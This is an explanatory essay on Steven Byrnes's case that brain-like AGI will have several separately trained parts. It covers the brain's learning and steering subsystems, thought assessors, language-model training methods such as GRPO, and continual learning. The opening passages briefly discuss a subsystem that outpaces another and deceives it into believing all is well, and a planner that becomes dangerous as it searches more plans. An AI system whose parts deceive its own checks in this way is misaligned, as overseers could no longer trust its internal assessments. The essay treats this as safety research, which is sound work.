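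The essay argues that ordinary gradient descent doesn't produce such bargains. It adjusts each part to do well on the inputs that part receives, and doesn't reward the part for influencing later inputs. If stopping the thief improves immediate results, training favours doing so. The essay restricts this argument to parts that optimize immediate results, and notes that temporal-difference learning might behave differently. The argument applies well to a world model trained on prediction, but is less reassuring about a value function trained by temporal differences or a planner that looks far ahead.

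Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski are more wary of parts with different aims. In "Subsystem Alignment", from their series *Embedded Agency* (2019), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they describe an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may fool the first into believing that all is well. Garrabrant and Demski concede that treating the parts as separate agents is not very realistic. They also think the problem might not be hard for parts that humans design entirely, and worry more about parts that a search process finds. Byrnes's agent is a mixture, since people design the division into parts and training determines what each part computes.

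They also recommend that a design not rely on its parts being similarly powerful. An agent that plans can easily break this rule. Extra computing time lets the planner compare more plans but doesn't by itself improve the value function, so an agent that is safe when it compares 10 plans may be dangerous when it compares 100,000.

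## Why does Byrnes expect brain-like AGI to have several trained parts?

Conflicts between a planner and a value function matter only if powerful AI will have both. Byrnes expects that it will, because he thinks the human brain has something similar. By "brain-like AGI" he means artificial general intelligence that uses learning algorithms similar to the brain's. He regards such AGI as a threat to prepare for, much as an earthquake-safety engineer regards earthquakes.

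Byrnes argues that most of the brain learns what it knows within a lifetime, and that its learned parts do different jobs and learn from different signals. He concludes that the genome resembles the source code of a machine-learning system. He expects engineers to write the equivalent code themselves, so they will know what parts it has.

### Learning from scratch

A part of the brain "learns from scratch", in Byrnes's terms, if its outputs are random at first and become useful only through experience. A memory that starts out empty also counts. In *Two subsystems*, from his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised 2026), he puts more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume in this category, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls these regions together the learning subsystem.

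The size of the genome gives this some support. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, and the brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons). That is less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses, so the genome can't specify each synapse's strength separately. But a short program can generate an elaborate structure, so the cortex could still start with a good deal of built-in structure.

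Byrnes also compares species. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. He concludes that flexible intelligence requires a very large learning subsystem. The figures fit that conclusion, but they measure only size, and a cortex full of innate machinery could explain them equally well.

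In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as an ally and says a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms comes closest to his view. He lists among his opponents the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Other opponents compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already pretrained.

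If Pinker's side is right, the brain has more distinct parts than Byrnes thinks. That would weaken his expectation that engineers can reproduce the brain, since they would have to work out all those modules or find a learning algorithm that makes them unnecessary.

### The steering subsystem and the thought assessors

Byrnes calls the remaining tenth of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. It contains innate rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and sends training signals to the learning subsystem. A human brainstem might send a reward for gaining social status, while a squirrel's might send one for burying nuts. Byrnes uses these different rewards to explain why animals with similar learning algorithms turn out so different.

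Byrnes says that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and that both have grown more elaborate since. His division resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, but he rejects that theory's claim that evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one.

The two subsystems even process vision separately. A mouse flees from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Its visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but evolution couldn't have wired an escape reflex to the neurons involved, because the mouse's experience determines which ones they are. The reflex relies instead on the superior colliculus, an innate visual area in the brainstem.

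The same difficulty arises for rewards. People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, yet no innate circuit can contain the concept "colleague". Byrnes's solution is a set of learned circuits he calls thought assessors. Each one receives input from many neurons in the world model and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem.

Laughter shows how this could work. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus make a baby laugh when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat, as in tickling or peekaboo. A thought assessor learns which patterns of activity in the world model precede laughter, and inputs that don't help it predict laughter lose their influence. As the child comes to understand awkwardness and surprise, the assessor can learn those patterns too, so the adult laughs at jokes that the hypothalamus can't understand.

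One thought assessor predicts how rewarding a thought will be, so it acts as the value function. Others, possibly hundreds or thousands, predict responses such as crying, goosebumps or running away. *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished* (2022) therefore compares brain-like AGI to an actor-critic agent with a "multi-dimensional value function". Each assessor has its own training signal, so each is a separate trained component. The world model is another, and it learns from prediction errors.

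The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, whom Byrnes thanks as a collaborator, reviews the evidence in an article for Asterisk. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird has memorised from its tutor, but this feedback is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions hold many special-purpose instincts while the cortex repeats a simpler learning circuit.

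The research on flies is good evidence that a brain can train different parts with different signals, and the research on songbirds is good evidence that reward can depend on something learned. Neither shows that humans have thousands of thought assessors. Marblestone calls the theory far from validated in its details and thinks that testing it would require huge brain-mapping projects. But the forecast about AGI doesn't depend on all those details, because a brain with one world model, one value function and one source of reward would already have several trained parts.

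### The genome as source code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes extends his comparison between the genome and a programmer's code. If an engineer writes a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the training run corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, and the trained player corresponds to an adult's thinking. The engineer corresponds to evolution, which produced the genome.

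By one estimate, about 7.5 megabytes of the genome specify the brain. Byrnes thinks this part of the genome contains much the same things as a machine-learning project: several learning algorithms, the network layout, settings such as learning rates, a reward function and various loss functions. It also contains instructions for routine bodily functions, such as controlling heart rate, which an AGI wouldn't need.

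The rival picture models AI development on evolution. As Byrnes describes it, an automated "outer" algorithm searches for an "inner" one, which is a complete AGI that can work without the outer algorithm. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so the programmers don't understand what it finds. The search might produce a single black box in which a world model, a planner and a set of values are tangled together. Byrnes names *Risks from Learned Optimization* as perhaps the most explicit discussion of this possibility.

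Byrnes objects only to the combination of all three. He thinks engineers may well use automated searches to tune learning rates or network sizes, but humans would still have designed the algorithm. He also expects AGI to keep learning while it works, as people do, so the inner algorithm wouldn't be complete by itself.

Byrnes argues partly from the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't develop their aircraft by generating random designs and selecting the ones that flew. Similarly, humans invented all the well-known learning algorithms, including temporal-difference learning.

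Byrnes explains this pattern by arguing that automated search suits algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for a person to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs is a good example, since it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture countless details of how trucks look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles, and testing one can take a supercomputer weeks. A search that tried 10,000 of them at a month each would need more than 800 years of supercomputer time. Byrnes adds that a learning algorithm inside a black box would probably run many orders of magnitude more slowly, because neither programmers nor their software tools could optimise it.

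In *My AGI threat model*, Byrnes treats brain research as a second way to arrive at such code, which AI researchers might also develop by improving model-based reinforcement learning.

These are good reasons to expect humans to write the learning algorithm, but they don't show that it will train several parts. Humans also wrote the code that trains a language model to predict text, and that code has a single loss. To expect several parts, we need evidence from the brain, or evidence that one general network isn't enough.

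### The case for one network

Language models are the best evidence against Byrnes's forecast. Many AI researchers think a large enough model could contain so much knowledge and such sophisticated internal processing that it wouldn't need a separate world model or the ability to keep learning. Marblestone says that if they are right, people can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain.

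Byrnes conceded in 2021 that GPT-3, an early large language model, is a learning algorithm of a sort, and that an automated search found it. Its early layers extract information from the input text, and its later layers use that information. But he didn't think it was the right sort of learning algorithm for AGI.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that neatly separated designs also require a lot of computation. A summary of his *Orthogonality is expensive* contrasts agents that have distinct world models, values and planners with model-free agents, which learn a policy or value function directly from reward. A model-free agent does its heavy computation during training and can then act with little. For example, a planner that compares 1,000 plans of 15 steps each needs 15,000 predictions from its world model before every decision, while a trained policy runs once.

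Millidge grants that an agent with only a policy is less general, even though it is more efficient. If a delivery robot becomes a night watchman, its map of the building is still accurate. A robot with a separate world model can plan new routes as soon as it has new values, while a robot with only a policy has to learn new habits. The policy-only agent's efficiency advantage is therefore largest when it does the same kind of task many times, and smallest for the open-ended work that people want from AGI.

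His point also applies more to how an agent acts than to how it learns. The Dreamer agents, for example, avoid the computation that planning requires and still have several trained parts.

### How developers train language models

Training a language model starts with one network and one loss, but the next stage often adds more components. In a method that OpenAI used for its early assistants, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model, now acting as a policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a value function learns to predict the score while an answer is still incomplete. The policy learns from the difference between the score and the prediction, much as the delivery robot does. The three components learn from different signals, although users normally interact with only the policy.

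In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

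DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. In mathematics a simple program can check the final answer, so training doesn't need a reward model either, and the policy is the only trained component left. By 2026 training on automatically checked tasks had become so standard that Byrnes treated it as part of what "language model" means. The leading American companies don't publish their full methods, so outsiders can't tell how many of them still train a value function.

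GRPO shows that engineers will remove a trained part when they find a substitute that takes less compute. But the substitute only works if the agent can attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. A company can generate eight solutions to an equation, but it can't found the same business eight times and compare the results after five years. An agent doing that kind of work would benefit much more from a value function that could estimate after a week whether things were going well.

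Language-model agents already do useful work over shorter periods. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the host, software engineer Liron Shapira, said a coding agent could finish in thirty minutes a job that would have taken him a whole weekend. Byrnes believed such reports, but said that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data.

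Shapira's account of a weekend's work is evidence that language-model agents can do some skilled programming quickly, but it doesn't settle whether they can do everything people do. Byrnes's own example of what language models can't do, from January 2026, is a much larger task: founding a company and building it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help.

### Byrnes's reply

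In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes attributes human intelligence to a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He considers it "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (large language models). Nobody knows how this algorithm works, but he expects someone to reverse-engineer or reinvent it eventually. He guessed that methods like those used for LLMs would plateau before reaching AGI.

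Byrnes has since dropped the word "plateau". In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he points out that chess programs improve every year and still won't take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always being bad at others that matter. He also admitted to Shapira that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can now do. The revised claim is harder to refute than the old one, because only progress in the particular abilities he has in mind would contradict it.

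The main one is continual learning, which means permanently changing one's own parameters while working, so that new knowledge can build on earlier new knowledge. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a language model with fixed parameters can't get this ability by imitating people who have it. When readers objected, he described a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then reads linear algebra textbooks without changing its parameters. He predicts that it could never build on what it read, because nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to work through all these ideas each time it produces a word. A human student would need weeks to learn the subject, and her brain would change as she learned.

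One reader replied that the model can write down what it has worked out, then read its notes and build on them. Reinforcement learning could also teach it to write notes it can easily use. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more pages of a textbook the model doesn't understand. The reader has a point, because reasoning models already solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps. It's unknown whether this would work for an entire new field, since Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

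Others expect a more practical solution. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and note-taking will make language models' "continual learning" quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is evidence that the problem is easier than it looks. It also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that the problem is a major bottleneck.

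Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually solve continual learning with an explicit learning algorithm, written by programmers, that keeps updating the parameters. That would fit his claim that humans will design the learning process. But a single network could also keep learning from a single loss, so the need for continual learning doesn't by itself show that AGI needs several trained parts.

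Byrnes also expects several trained parts because people, like AlphaZero, discover things nobody has shown them. Reward can provide a training signal for that, but imitation can't. Language models trained with GRPO already learn from reward without a value function, so the case for a separate value function depends on tasks where reward comes late and the agent can't start over.
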